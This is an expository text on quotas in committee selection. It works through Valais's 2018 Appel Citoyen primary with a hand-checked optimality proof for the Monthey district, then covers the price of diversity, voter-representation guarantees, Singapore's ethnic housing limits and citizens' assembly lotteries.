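The largest test used Glasgow's 2007 council elections, with 208 candidates and 188,376 voters, whose top three choices counted as approvals. The committee had to include someone from every ward and no more than two members of any party. The party rule alone made the computation up to 14 times slower than with neither rule. Adding the ward rule brought the time back to about that baseline, so an extra constraint can speed up the solver. Each timing comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

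The voting rule mattered more. Chamberlin–Courant was typically 5 to 100 times faster than Proportional Approval Voting, probably because each voter's score can take only two values. Surprisingly, it was also that much faster than adding up approvals, which is the easiest rule in theory. The general program has separate score variables for every ballot even when vote totals would be enough, so the simpler program is better for an organisation that only adds up votes.

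## A Swiss primary election counted by integer program

In 2018 Appel Citoyen, a citizens' movement in the Swiss canton of Valais, used an integer program to choose 96 election candidates. Its supporters voted first on the quotas and then on the candidates. Evéquoz and colleagues call this procedure the Representation Pact, and they published one district's votes in enough detail to check the result by hand.

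Two of the four authors, Florian Evéquoz and Johan Rochel, sat on the movement's board during the primaries and later became members of the assembly it was choosing candidates for. Readers can check the arithmetic, but the account of how candidates and critics reacted comes partly from people who helped run the election.

### Two votes, three months apart

The canton was about to elect an assembly of 130 members to write a new constitution. *Le Pacte de Représentation* (Rochel and Evéquoz, 2019) dates the vote on quotas to June 2018 and the vote on candidates to September 2018. The assembly election followed on 25 November 2018, according to an official notice from the Canton du Valais (2024).

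The primaries filled places on the movement's lists, one for each of eight districts. These lists then competed with other parties' lists under proportional representation. The quotas therefore guaranteed the make-up of the lists, but not of the 16 seats that Appel Citoyen won.

The board proposed three quota rules and published their consequences for each district before the vote. Anyone living in Valais, including foreigners, could register. Of the 453 people who registered, 347 (76.6%) voted, and they approved all three rules.

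| Rule | Yes | No | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: as many women as men, or a difference of one if the number of places is odd | 74.9% | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Age: minimums for people aged 18–30, 31–65 and over 65 | 76.9% | 17.6% | 5.5% |
| Region: minimums for areas within each district, according to population | 70.0% | 21.6% | 8.4% |

The movement invited people to stand only after that, and told them that the quotas would apply. It attracted 151 candidates, 77 men and 74 women, for the 96 places. One woman wrote in a newspaper that she stood because the method gave women a real chance of winning a place.

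Of 1,905 registered voters, 1,308 (about 69%) took part in the second vote. They could support as many candidates as their district had places, and their ballots did not have to meet the quotas.

The final lists had 48 women and 48 men. Of these, 27 were aged 18–30, 54 were aged 31–65 and 15 were over 65. They came from 40 of the 63 municipalities in the eight districts.

The quotas alone settled 31 of the places, because some labels had only as many candidates as the quota required. This happened with age in four districts, gender in four and region in three. The other 120 candidates competed for the remaining 65 places.

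### The quotas and votes in Monthey

The district of Monthey had 28 candidates for 17 places. Its 331 voters cast 1,931 votes, an average of 5.8 each.

| Label | Places required | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | at least 5 | 14 |
| Region 2 | at least 4 | 7 |
| Region 3 | at least 3 | 4 |
| Region 4 | at least 2 | 3 |
| Men | exactly 8 | 16 |
| Women | exactly 9 | 12 |
| Aged 18–30 | at least 4 | 8 |
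| Aged 31–65 | at least 7 | 16 |
| Over 65 | at least 4 | 4 |

Evéquoz and colleagues give the age minimums in their text as 10%, 40% and 10%, which would require 2, 7 and 2 people for 17 places. But their table for Monthey and their printed integer program both require 4, 7 and 4, so the calculations below use those numbers.

| Candidate | Gender | Age | Region | Votes | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
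| A | man | 31–65 | 1 | 166 | yes |
| B | woman | 31–65 | 1 | 128 | yes |
| C | woman | 31–65 | 2 | 121 | yes |
| D | man | 18–30 | 1 | 114 | yes |
| E | woman | 31–65 | 1 | 111 | yes |
| F | woman | 18–30 | 3 | 92 | yes |
| G | woman | 31–65 | 2 | 90 | yes |
| H | man | 31–65 | 4 | 89 | yes |
| I | man | over 65 | 4 | 75 | yes |
| J | woman | 31–65 | 1 | 73 | yes |
| K | woman | 18–30 | 2 | 73 | yes |
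| L | woman | 18–30 | 2 | 70 | yes |
| M | man | over 65 | 1 | 70 | yes |
| N | man | 31–65 | 1 | 64 | no |
| O | man | 31–65 | 1 | 58 | no |
| P | woman | 18–30 | 1 | 57 | no |
| Q | woman | 31–65 | 2 | 56 | no |
| R | man | 18–30 | 1 | 56 | no |
| S | man | 31–65 | 3 | 49 | yes |
| T | man | over 65 | 1 | 47 | yes |
| U | man | 31–65 | 1 | 45 | no |
| V | man | 31–65 | 1 | 45 | no |
| W | woman | 31–65 | 3 | 45 | yes |
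| X | man | 18–30 | 3 | 42 | no |
| Y | woman | 18–30 | 2 | 29 | no |
| Z | man | over 65 | 1 | 27 | yes |

The published table leaves out the two candidates with the fewest votes. The district's totals imply that both were men aged 31–65, one from region 2 and one from region 4, and that they had 39 votes between them.

### Proving the result by hand

The winning list has 1,440 votes, and we can prove that no feasible list has more without examining the 21 million possible lists.

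- All four candidates over 65 must be on the list. I, M, T and Z have 219 votes in total.
- At least three people must come from region 3. The best three are F, S and W, with 186 votes.
- The ten most popular of the remaining candidates are A, B, C, D, E, G, H, J, K and L, with 1,035 votes.

Therefore, no feasible list can have more than 219 + 186 + 1,035 = 1,440 votes. (Including the fourth candidate from region 3 would only replace L's 70 votes with X's 42.) The 17 people named above reach this limit. They are eight men and nine women, with 8, 4, 3 and 2 people from the four regions; four are aged 18–30, nine are 31–65 and four are over 65. The list meets every quota, so it is optimal.

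Three category systems can make the problem NP-hard in general, but this proof needs only the age and region rules, because the best list under those two happens to have the required number of men and women.

The proof can also be written using bonus votes, which correspond to the multipliers in a solver's certificate. If each candidate over 65 receives 43 extra votes and each candidate from region 3 receives 25, the winners are exactly the top 17, with an adjusted total of 1,687. Every feasible list receives at least 4 × 43 + 3 × 25 = 247 bonus votes, so its real total cannot exceed 1,687 − 247 = 1,440.

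Without quotas, the top 17 candidates would have had a total of 1,507 votes. The quotas lowered this total by 67 votes (a price of diversity of about 1.05), the largest drop in any of the eight districts. In four districts, the quotas did not lower the total.

In Monthey, the region rule alone would have lowered the elected candidates' vote total by 19, and the age rule alone by 39. Together they lowered it by 67, because N and O would have kept their places under either rule alone but lost them when both applied. The gender rule did not lower the total any further. Women would have won nine or ten of the 17 places without any quotas, depending on how the movement broke a tie between Q and R for the last place.

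The discrepancy in the age percentages would have affected two places. With minimums of 2, 7 and 2, N and O would have won instead of T and Z, and the list would have had 1,488 votes.

### Explaining the result to losing candidates

Candidate N lost with 64 votes, while S, T, W and Z won with 49, 47, 45 and 27. Evéquoz and colleagues, who report that losing candidates wanted to know why, offer an explanation that requires no knowledge of integer programming.

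The 13 most popular candidates, A to M, all won. That left four places, two of which had to go to T and Z because of the age quota. F was the only winner from region 3 so far, so the last two places had to go to that region. The list still needed one man and one woman, so those places went to S and W, the most popular remaining man and woman from region 3.

This explanation starts by assuming that A to M win, so it doesn't prove that the list is optimal. The authors acknowledge that such reasoning will not always find the solution. It works in Monthey, and it also shows that the result does not depend on maximising total votes. The leximax and leximin orders, which use only the candidates' ranking, select the same 17 people.

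The bonus votes do not show how many more votes a losing candidate needed to win. N needed 122 votes; exceeding 70, the lowest adjusted total among the winners, would not have been enough.

Only two of the eight men's places were open to N. The four candidates over 65 were all men. Region 3 had only two women, so at least one of its three places had to go to a man. Region 4 had only male candidates, and one of them had to win in addition to candidate I. A and D held the other two places with 166 and 114 votes. Replacing D with N would also have left only three people under 31, so X would have had to replace S, lowering the total by seven votes. N therefore needed more than 114 + 7 = 121 votes.

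The same reasoning gives the number of votes that each of the five most popular losing candidates needed, if nobody else's total had changed.

| Candidate | Votes received | Votes needed | Who would have lost a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 64 | 122 | D and S (X would also have joined) |
| O | 58 | 122 | D and S (X would also have joined) |
| P | 57 | 74 | J |
| Q | 56 | 74 | J |
| R | 56 | 115 | D |

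Without the gender quota, N would have needed only 74 votes, enough to overtake J. A quota can therefore make it much harder for a particular candidate to win even when it does not reduce the list's total. In general, finding how many votes a candidate needs requires changing that candidate's votes and solving the program again. Evéquoz and colleagues built a tool of this kind for a past national election, which lets people test how their own characteristics would affect their chances.

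For approval voting without quotas, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, explain a committee by assigning each voter a budget. Each winner costs one unit, which the winner's supporters pay together. A losing candidate's supporters may have at most one unit left in total, since with more they could have paid for that candidate too. The payments show who backed each winner, and the budgets show how evenly the voters shared influence.

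In the simplest version, all supporters of a winner pay the same amount. Each of Z's 27 supporters in Monthey would pay 1/27 for him, while each of A's 166 supporters would pay 1/166. By this measure, a vote for Z had about six times as much influence as a vote for A. Boehmer and colleagues consider equal payments too crude and propose a method in which voters gradually gain and spend their budgets. Either method could reveal unequal influence in a quota election, but neither would show that the quotas caused it.

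### Objections to the count

Critics objected that the candidates with the most votes should win. Evéquoz and colleagues reply that ordinary elections often break this rule. Under proportional representation, a candidate from a small party may win with fewer personal votes than a losing candidate from a large one. A candidate in a small district may also win with fewer votes than a losing candidate in a large one.

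The comparison with districts is weak, because N and Z sought votes from the same 331 people. Rochel and Evéquoz mention a closer precedent in the canton of Neuchâtel, which elects its parliament from a single constituency but guarantees a minimum number of seats to each of five regions.

Their main defence is that voters chose the quotas themselves before they knew who would stand. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the organisers designed the rules to favour particular candidates. But only 347 people voted on the quotas, so at least 961 of the 1,308 people who later voted on candidates had not voted on them. The board also chose which three rules to propose. Rochel and Evéquoz acknowledge that the movement could have invited all its members to suggest rules.

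A local commentator complained that "candidates were chosen by a robot". Rochel and Evéquoz answer that the algorithm has no discretion and only finds the best solution to a problem that the two votes define. The proof for Monthey supports them, since anyone can obtain the same list by hand. The people who set up the program still choose some things, such as the exact minimums and the use of total votes as the score. Evéquoz and colleagues also note that Valais already uses a complicated method to allocate seats in its parliament, and that such methods can be practically impossible to apply without a computer.

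Another objection is that quotas reduce people to one trait, so that an older candidate wins only because of his age. The authors reply that the quotas apply to one election and that voters can change them for the next. Rochel and Evéquoz cite a 2019 proposal in Neuchâtel to require equal numbers of women and men in the cantonal parliament for three terms, or 12 years. The parliament narrowly rejected it. Following the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, they also argue that members of a group may share experiences without sharing a fixed nature.

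These replies do not fully answer the objection in Z's case. He would have won a place with no votes, because Monthey needed four candidates over 65 and had only four; a fifth would have given voters a choice. Evéquoz and colleagues themselves say that an election loses its purpose if only one list can meet the quotas, and they urge organisers to recruit more candidates from the groups concerned.

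They also criticise the habit of contrasting gender quotas with competence, since people seldom do the same with regional quotas. The Monthey votes support this criticism, because the region and age rules changed who won, while the gender rule did not reduce the list's vote total.

### Publishing and auditing the count

An audit has to check the candidates' labels as well as the votes, because one wrong age or address can change the winning list. Evéquoz and colleagues therefore advise organisers to publish every candidate's labels before the vote so people can report mistakes.

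Appel Citoyen published the anonymous ballots and the source code of the counting program. Each voter received a private code that also appeared beside their ballot in the published file, so they could confirm that the count included their vote. The code would also let voters prove to others how they had voted, which could encourage vote-buying or intimidation in an election with more at stake.

Anyone can check that a list meets the quotas by counting its members, but checking that no better list exists is harder. Evéquoz and colleagues recommend independent auditors and, ideally, an open-source solver. Because many solvers are proprietary, they also suggest comparing the results of several solvers from different sources. Auditors should make sure that these solvers are different. The paper names CVXPY and CPLEX, but CVXPY is an interface that passes the problem to a separate solver, which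 may be CPLEX.

Auditors also need to check the solver's stopping rule. By default, CPLEX and Gurobi accept a solution once the optimality gap is below 0.01%. For Monthey's 1,440 votes that is less than one vote, but for a list with a million votes it is 100 votes. The organisers should therefore set the permitted gap to less than one vote. A certificate like the one for Monthey is better evidence than agreement between solvers.

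The primaries took less than a second to count, and the authors expect other elections with three rules to take seconds. They estimate that about ten rules would take an hour, but report no timings to support this. They prefer to limit the number of rules to three, mainly so that people can understand and verify the result. Rochel and Evéquoz warn that more complicated mathematics can make the choice of winners seem almost magical.

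### Ties and missing candidates

Even with a tie-breaking rule agreed in advance, the organisers need to test for ties, because two solvers may return different winners and both be correct.

In Monthey, the upper bound of 1,440 makes this test easy. Only two changes to the winning list would cost fewer than seven votes:

- Replacing W with X would cost three votes, but the list would have nine men.
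- Replacing L with N would cost six votes, but the list would have nine men and only three people from region 2.

The next best feasible list replaces S with X and has 1,433 votes. A tie would have required at least seven missing or extra votes.

Monthey also came close to having no feasible list. If any candidate over 65 had withdrawn, only three people would have remained for four reserved places. Evéquoz and colleagues suggest two fallback rules. One lowers the minimum to the number of available candidates and opens the remaining places to everyone. The other drops an entire quota rule, starting with the one that voters ranked lowest in the first vote.

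These fallback rules can produce different winners. If Z had withdrawn, lowering the minimum to three would have given his place to N, for a total of 1,477 votes. Dropping the age rule instead would have given places to N and O, for a total of 1,488, and T would have lost his place.

Organisers can reduce the risk by setting lower minimums, or by treating quotas as targets that a list may miss at a penalty. Evéquoz and colleagues give the example of a list of ten that reserves two places for people aged 18–35, four for people aged 36–64 and two for people aged 65 and over. The other two places can go to candidates of any age.

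## What quotas cost and who bears it

Quotas rule out some committees, so they can lower the best possible score but never raise it. Bredereck and colleagues measure the loss by the price of diversity, which is the best score without quotas divided by the best score with them. A price of 1 means the quotas don't lower the best score. A price of 1.25 means the best committee that meets the quotas has 80% of the best score possible without them. In Monthey, where the quotas lowered the best score by 67 votes, the price was about 1.05.

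They warn readers not to take the word "price" literally. The score covers only what the voting rule counts, and a diverse committee often produces better results for society in ways the score doesn't capture. A price of 1.25 therefore doesn't mean the committee is 20% worse at its job.

### How high the price can go

In general, there is no limit to the factor by which quotas can reduce a committee's total votes. If the quotas reserve every seat for a region whose candidates have one vote each, while candidates elsewhere have 1,000 each, the committee's total is one-thousandth of what it would be without quotas.

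Bredereck and colleagues prove that the price is at most 2 for a committee split equally between two labels, such as women and men. The bound holds for additive scores and for submodular ones such as Chamberlin–Courant, as long as the pool has enough women and enough men to fill half the seats each.

1. Take the best committee without quotas. At least one label has h or more members on it, say men. Put h of the men in one group and the other h members in a second group.
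2. The scores of the two groups add up to at least the score of the whole committee, so one of the groups has at least half of it.
3. Neither group has more than h men or h women, so adding candidates can turn either one into a balanced committee. Adding candidates never lowers the score.

The printed proof uses only the first group, which can have less than half the score. The price is exactly 2 if all the men have the same number of votes and the women have none.

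When quotas set only minimums, a committee can meet them with some of its seats and give the rest to the strongest members of the committee that would win without quotas. If s candidates can meet all the minimums in a committee of k, the best score without quotas is therefore at most k/(k − s) times the best score with them.

Suppose a committee of 20 needs at least eight women and six juniors. If no woman is a junior, meeting both minimums takes 14 people, which leaves six seats free, and the bound is 20/6, or 3.33. If six of the women are juniors, eight people are enough, which leaves 12 seats free, and the bound falls to 20/12, or 1.67. Recruiting candidates who count toward several quotas can therefore reduce the loss that quotas cause.

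Bredereck and colleagues expect a bounded price only if the quotas are not very restrictive or the voters' preferences are partly in line with them. In *On the price of diversity for multiwinner elections*, Diss, Gassi and Kamwa (2026) study the price for rules that score candidates by their positions on the ballots. Their diversity requirements apply to the ballots themselves. For example, voters may have to alternate between men and women in their rankings. This requirement does not guarantee a mixed committee, since voters who all rank the same men highly may each prefer a different woman.

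### What looser quotas recover

Small changes in the limits can greatly affect how many votes are lost. In Monthey, the lower age minimums given in the study's text would have recovered 48 of the 67 lost votes.

*Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* reports simulations in which committees that met the quotas scored close to the unconstrained optimum. It also describes quotas that are easy to meet, with limits at least five percentage points below and above each label's share of the candidates. For example, a label that 40% of the candidates carry could take anywhere from 35% to 45% of the seats. A random committee is likely to meet these quotas. If voters ignore the labels, the most popular candidates resemble a random committee, so the quotas will probably not lower the committee's score.

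This depends on the committee being large. With 1,000 seats and a large pool, a random committee would meet the limits for that label more than 99% of the time. With 20 seats the limits are 7 and 9, and a random committee would meet them only about half the time.

### When candidate quotas hurt a group of voters

The price of diversity is a single number for the whole electorate, so it does not show which voters lose. Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, gives an example in which a quota for candidates leaves a small group of voters with nobody it chose. ("DiRe" stands for diverse and representative.)

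Four voters elect a committee of two from four candidates, the men M1 and M2 and the women W1 and W2. The three voters from California rank them M1, M2, W1, W2. The one voter from Illinois ranks them W2, M2, W1, M1. A committee's score is its members' total Borda points. On their own, the Californians would elect M1 and M2, and the Illinois voter would elect W2 and M2.

| Committee | Total points | Points from each Californian | Points from the Illinois voter | One man and one woman | A winner from each state's own choice |
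|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 | 17 | 5 | 2 | no | yes |
| M1, W1 | 13 | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| M1, W2 | 12 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| M2, W1 | 12 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| M2, W2 | 11 | 2 | 5 | yes | yes |
| W1, W2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | no | no |

Without quotas, M1 and M2 win, and M2 is acceptable to both states. If the committee must have one man and one woman, M1 and W1 win. The Illinois voter loses half of an already low score, while each Californian loses a fifth. Relia therefore adds a second kind of requirement, which guarantees each group of voters a minimum number of seats for candidates it would have elected alone. Two committees then tie for first place with 12 points, and the ratio of the winning score without quotas to the winning score with them rises from 17/13, or 1.31, to 17/12, or 1.42.

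The guarantee concerns which voters support a candidate, rather than the candidate's own group. A woman on the committee may not be one of the candidates women voters prefer. Relia argues that an election should keep the requirements for candidate diversity and voter representation separate, even when candidates and voters have the same labels.

In an integer program, the guarantee needs only one extra row for each group of voters:

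```
group P      sum of x_c over the candidates P would elect alone ≥ r_P
```

Relia sets only minimums, and considers maximums undesirable in an election.

### Why these guarantees are hard to meet

Satisfying quotas for candidates becomes NP-hard when candidates are classified in three ways. Satisfying guarantees for voters is NP-hard even with no candidate quotas, voters divided in only one way, such as by state, and only one seat guaranteed to each group. This is because a candidate has one home region but may be a favourite in any number of states.

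Relia's proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether k points in a network can touch all of its lines. Each point becomes a candidate, and each line becomes a group of voters whose two favourites are the line's endpoints. Filler candidates complete the committee each group would elect, but no filler appears in more than one group's committee, so electing a filler is never better than electing one of that group's two favourites. A committee of k can represent every group exactly when k points can touch every line.

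*DiRe Committee* also has results for combinations of voter guarantees and candidate quotas, but some of these use artificial categories that contain every candidate. *On the Complexity of Finding a Diverse and Representative Committee* calls such assumptions about the grouping a major limitation of the earlier results and gives a classification without them.

If each group needs only one representative, finding a small committee is computationally manageable. An algorithm can pick any group without a representative and try each of the k candidates whom that group would elect. It repeats this until every group has a representative or all k seats are full. This creates at most k^k branches, or 3,125 for five seats, regardless of the number of groups. Relia gives a somewhat faster version.

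Relia also states that meeting candidate quotas with three or more category systems is W[2]-hard when the parameter is committee size, which would make a similar algorithm unlikely. This can be true only if the number of category systems is allowed to grow. If there are three systems and every label needs at least one seat, a committee of k members can cover at most 3k labels, so the earlier method for few labels applies.

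### A heuristic and its timings

Relia wrote a two-stage search algorithm to find committees that meet both kinds of requirement. The first stage looks for pairs of requirements that conflict. For example, a committee of six can meet a minimum of four for one label and three for another only if it includes a candidate with both labels. This stage also removes candidates whose election would make another requirement impossible to meet.

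The second stage builds committees one member at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. It starts with the requirement that has the fewest candidates per seat still needed, and first tries the candidates who help with the most requirements. Conflicts among three or more requirements can pass the first stage, so only this search can detect them.

Relia tested the algorithm on artificial elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and six seats, and limited each run to 2,000 seconds. About 19% of the 525 runs reached this limit, compared with 94% for a search through all committees. The runs that finished took an average of 566 seconds for Borda and Chamberlin–Courant and 724 seconds for Monroe's rule. In 63% of cases, the first committee the algorithm found, in under two minutes, was already the best.

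*DiRe Committee* concludes that the algorithm has a clear advantage over integer programming, but Relia based the comparison on published times for Monroe's rule without quotas and did not run a solver on these elections. In the published tests, some integer programs with nine seats, 30 candidates and 100 voters ran for more than an hour, and none with 200 voters finished within a day.

Monroe's rule needs a variable for every pair of a voter and a candidate, so we can infer little from these times about additive scores. For Borda, each artificial election needs only 50 yes-or-no variables. It needs at most 49 rows, because there were at most eight ways of dividing the candidates and voters, with no more than six groups in each. A solver would probably handle most of these programs much faster than the heuristic did.

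### Prices in real and artificial data

Relia also used two real datasets, although neither is an election of people. In one, 26 countries ranked ten Eurovision songs, and the algorithm had to choose five, including at least one from each region and at least one in each language. In the other, 193 countries had voted on 81 United Nations resolutions in 2014, and the algorithm had to choose 12, including at least two on each topic and at least six that counted as significant votes.

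Relia reports the score with constraints as a share of the score without them. The table converts these shares to prices of diversity.

| Dataset | First requirement | Second requirement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurovision | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| United Nations, 2014 | 1.01 | 1.01 | no feasible committee |

Each United Nations requirement alone lowered the score by only about 1%, yet no selection could meet both. A small loss from each requirement therefore doesn't show that they can be met together. An average can also hide impossible combinations. In the shorter 2022 conference version, Relia reports a mean share of 93% for the real data, but this covers only the five cases that had a solution.

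The algorithm finished each of these real cases in under 102 seconds.

In the artificial elections with randomly chosen minimums, the average price under Borda ranged from 1.01 with one category system for candidates to 2.33 with two for candidates and one for voters. Adding category systems also made it more likely that no committee was feasible. But when the minimums within each category system for candidates added up to less than the number of seats, a feasible committee existed in all but one case. When some guarantees could not be met, those of smaller voter groups failed disproportionately often, even under rules designed for proportional representation.

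### Sharing the loss

A committee that meets every guarantee may still reduce some voters' utility more than others'. Relia (2022) illustrates this in *Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* with an example in which ten voters from California and nine from Illinois elect four of eight candidates.

| State | Ranking |
|---|---|
| California | M1, M2, W1, W2, M4, M3, W4, W3 |
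| Illinois | M3, M4, W3, W4, M1, M2, W1, W2 |

M1, M2, W1 and W2 are white, and the other four are African-American. The committee must have two men and two women, two members of each race, and two of the four candidates that each state would elect alone. The score again uses Borda points.

Without these requirements the four men win, with 342 points, and every voter in both states contributes 18 points. The best committee that meets the requirements is M1, M4, W1 and W4, with 286 points. Each Californian contributes two fewer points to this committee, and each Illinois voter four fewer. The committee includes California's favourite, M1, but not Illinois's, M3.

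Relia proposes three standards for sharing the loss:

- **Favourites:** every group's top candidate wins a seat.
- **Equal points:** each group's ranking gives the same number of points to the committee.
- **Weighted points:** each group counts only the winners whom it would have elected alone, and divides their points by the most that its guaranteed number of winners could bring. The results must be equal.

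In the example, each state is guaranteed two seats, and its top two candidates would bring 7 + 6 = 13 points.

| Committee | Total | Points per voter (California, Illinois) | Both favourites | Weighted points (California, Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M4, W1, W4 | 286 | 16, 14 | no | 12/13, 10/13 |
| M1, M3, W1, W4 | 285 | 15, 15 | yes | 12/13, 11/13 |
| M1, M3, W1, W3 | 284 | 14, 16 | yes | 12/13, 12/13 |
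| M1, M3, W2, W4 | 266 | 14, 14 | yes | 11/13, 11/13 |

Equalizing points lowers the total score by only one point, and equalizing weighted points lowers it by two. Only the last committee meets all three standards. Neither state does better under it than the worse-off state did under the first committee, so the equality here comes entirely from taking points away from California.

Relia proves that finding a committee with equal points or equal weighted points is NP-hard, even without quotas or guarantees. For additive scores, though, all three standards can be added to the integer program without new variables. Requiring that a favourite be elected fixes one variable at 1, and the difference between two groups' points is a linear function of the x_c. An organisation can therefore limit this difference to, say, two points instead of demanding exact equality.

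Relia tested the standards on 1,681 United Nations resolutions from 2000 to 2020, choosing 12 for each year and treating the continents as the voter groups. The table compares the resulting scores with the best score that met the original requirements.

| Standard | Average share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Favourites | 88% |
| Equal points | 48% |
| Weighted points | 94% |

The share for equal points varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. In the artificial elections, exact equality was so rarely possible that Relia could not measure its cost.

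Whether a result is fair also depends on which groups one compares. In the United Nations data, the results on economic development were fair to every continent and to every economic group of countries, but not to economically underdeveloped countries in Africa. Relia attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in whole groups disappears or reverses in their subgroups. Brams found the same problem with candidates, since limits on regions and on specialties did not protect any particular combination of the two.

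### Singapore's ethnic quotas for housing

Quotas also affect welfare when a government allocates homes. *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems* (Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) studies public housing in Singapore, where about 82% of residents lived in flats run by the Housing and Development Board. In 1989 the government became concerned that ethnic enclaves were forming again, so it limited the share of flats that each ethnic group may occupy in a block.

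| Group | Share of population, 1989 | Limit per block, 1989 | Limit per block since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 76.0% | 87% | 87% |
| Malay | 15.1% | 25% | 25% |
| Indian and others | 8.9% | 13% | 15% |

Slightly lower limits apply to each neighbourhood, which consists of several blocks.

In the integer program, x_ij equals 1 if applicant i receives flat j, and u_ij is the value of flat j to applicant i. Applicants from ethnic group p can receive at most λ_pq flats in block q.

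```
maximise     sum of u_ij x_ij over all applicants and flats
applicants   sum of x_ij over all flats ≤ 1,  for each applicant i
flats        sum of x_ij over all applicants ≤ 1,  for each flat j
limits       sum of x_ij over applicants in p and flats in q ≤ λ_pq,  for each p and q
choices      x_ij = 0 or 1
```

Assigning flats differs from choosing a committee in two ways. First, the program must decide who gets which flat as well as who gets one, and the score measures the benefit to the recipients, whereas a committee's score usually measures its support among voters. Second, a committee must fill all its seats, so a limit on men forces it to include women. Flats can stay empty, so the housing limits can always be met, and a limit on Chinese residents does not force a block to include Malay or Indian residents. The only difficulty is finding the best assignment.

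### Why the limits make assignment hard

Without the ethnic limits, the problem is the classic assignment problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. Benabbou and colleagues show that adding the limits makes it NP-hard.

The earlier results on category systems help explain why. We can treat each possible match of an applicant with a flat as a candidate with labels from three category systems: the applicant, the flat, and the combination of ethnic group and block. If there is only one block, the third label depends only on the applicant's ethnic group, so the applicants are nested within the groups and two nested systems are enough. The same is true of flats and blocks if there is only one ethnic group. Both cases can be solved in polynomial time.

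A small example shows how the relaxation goes wrong. Applicants a and b belong to one ethnic group and c to another. Flats 1 and 2 are in the first block, and flat 3 is in the second. The quota allows at most one of a and b to live in the first block.

| Applicant | Acceptable flats |
|---|---|
| a | 1 |
| b | 2 or 3 |
| c | 1 or 3 |

If every acceptable match has a value of 1, the best assignment without the limit houses everyone, with a in flat 1, b in flat 2 and c in flat 3. The limit prevents a and b from both living in the first block. If b moves to flat 3, c has nowhere to go, so only two people get a flat and the price, the ratio of the two totals, is 3/2. The relaxation reaches 2.5 by setting the variable for each of the five acceptable matches to one half.

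Benabbou and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare. A greedy rule that repeatedly makes the most valuable permitted match guarantees only a third. Each match it makes can block up to three matches in the best assignment: one with the same applicant, one with the same flat and one under the same ethnic limit. Benabbou and colleagues also identify some kinds of preferences for which an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists.

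### How much welfare the limits can cost

The price of diversity for housing is the best welfare without the diversity limits divided by the best welfare with them. Benabbou and colleagues prove two upper bounds on this ratio that depend on the problem's parameters. A simple bound of this kind follows from the limits alone.

Suppose we take the best assignment without limits and, in each block, keep only the most valuable matches for each ethnic group, up to its limit. With 100 flats in a block and the 1989 limits, this keeps at least 87% of the welfare of Chinese residents, 25% of that of Malay residents and 13% of that of Indian and other residents. Total welfare without limits is therefore at most 100/13, or about 7.7, times the best total possible with them.

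It could only be that high if nearly all the welfare went to the group with the lowest limit. If each group's share of the welfare matched its share of the population in 1989, the assignment would keep at least

```
0.87 × 76.0% + 0.25 × 15.1% + 0.13 × 8.9%  ≈  71%
```

of the total, so the price would be at most about 1.41. Even this is a pessimistic figure, because it assumes that each group would fill whole blocks without the limits and that nobody who loses a flat finds another. But the calculation also shows that the possible loss is much greater for the two minorities, which could lose up to 75% and 87% of their welfare, than for the Chinese majority, which could lose up to 13%.

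Benabbou and colleagues also ran simulations with public data from Singapore and from Chicago, where some school places go to applicants by lottery, with a percentage limit for each socio-economic group. Many American school districts turned to socio-economic groups after the Supreme Court restricted the use of race in school admissions in 2007. Benabbou and colleagues conclude from their theory and simulations that such limits can significantly affect the efficiency of an allocation.

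### Who loses a flat

The program above assumes that a planner knows how much each applicant values each flat. Singapore instead uses a lottery, in which applicants take turns in random order to choose flats in blocks where their ethnic group has not reached its limit. Under this lottery, the welfare loss comes partly from the limits and partly from the random order, so Benabbou and colleagues examine the lottery separately from the best possible assignment.

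The limits can help or harm an applicant, depending on who is ahead of them in line. Suppose a Chinese applicant is 90th in line for a block of 100 flats. If 87 Chinese applicants have already chosen flats, she cannot take any of the empty ones. But suppose she is 105th and 40 of the people ahead of her are Malay. Only 25 of them can have a flat, so at least 11 flats are still free when her turn comes.

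The limits also apply to resales. A Chinese owner cannot sell to a Malay buyer if the block has already reached its Malay limit, so the policy can also affect people who got the flat they wanted.

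## Citizens' assemblies: quotas combined with a lottery

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected residents who meet for several days to study a public question and recommend what to do. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) reports that databases document well over a thousand such assemblies and similar bodies. One recommended repealing Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it in 2018.

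Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, but only about 2% to 5% accept. These volunteers form the pool, in which some groups, such as university graduates, are usually overrepresented. The organisers then draw the assembly from the pool, subject to quotas on age, gender, region, education and so on.

Nobody votes for the volunteers, so no feasible committee is better than another. The aim is to give all volunteers as equal a chance of being chosen as the quotas allow. The solution is therefore a lottery, which assigns a probability to each feasible committee. Running the usual program with every weight set to zero would also produce a feasible committee, but the solver's internal rules would determine which one, and some volunteers might never be chosen.

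### A pool of seven volunteers

Suppose a committee of two must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate.

| Volunteers | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | women | graduates |
| D, E | men | non-graduates |
| F | man | graduate |
| G | woman | non-graduate |

Seven committees are feasible. Six pair A, B or C with D or E, and the seventh pairs F with G. With two seats for seven people, the average chance of selection is 2/7, or about 29%. But the four graduates must share one seat, so at least one of them has a chance of 25% or less.

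### Building the lottery one committee at a time

With so few committees, a linear program could assign a probability to each. A real assembly has far too many possible committees for this. For example, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 20 people from a pool of 250, and even a small fraction of these would be too many to list.

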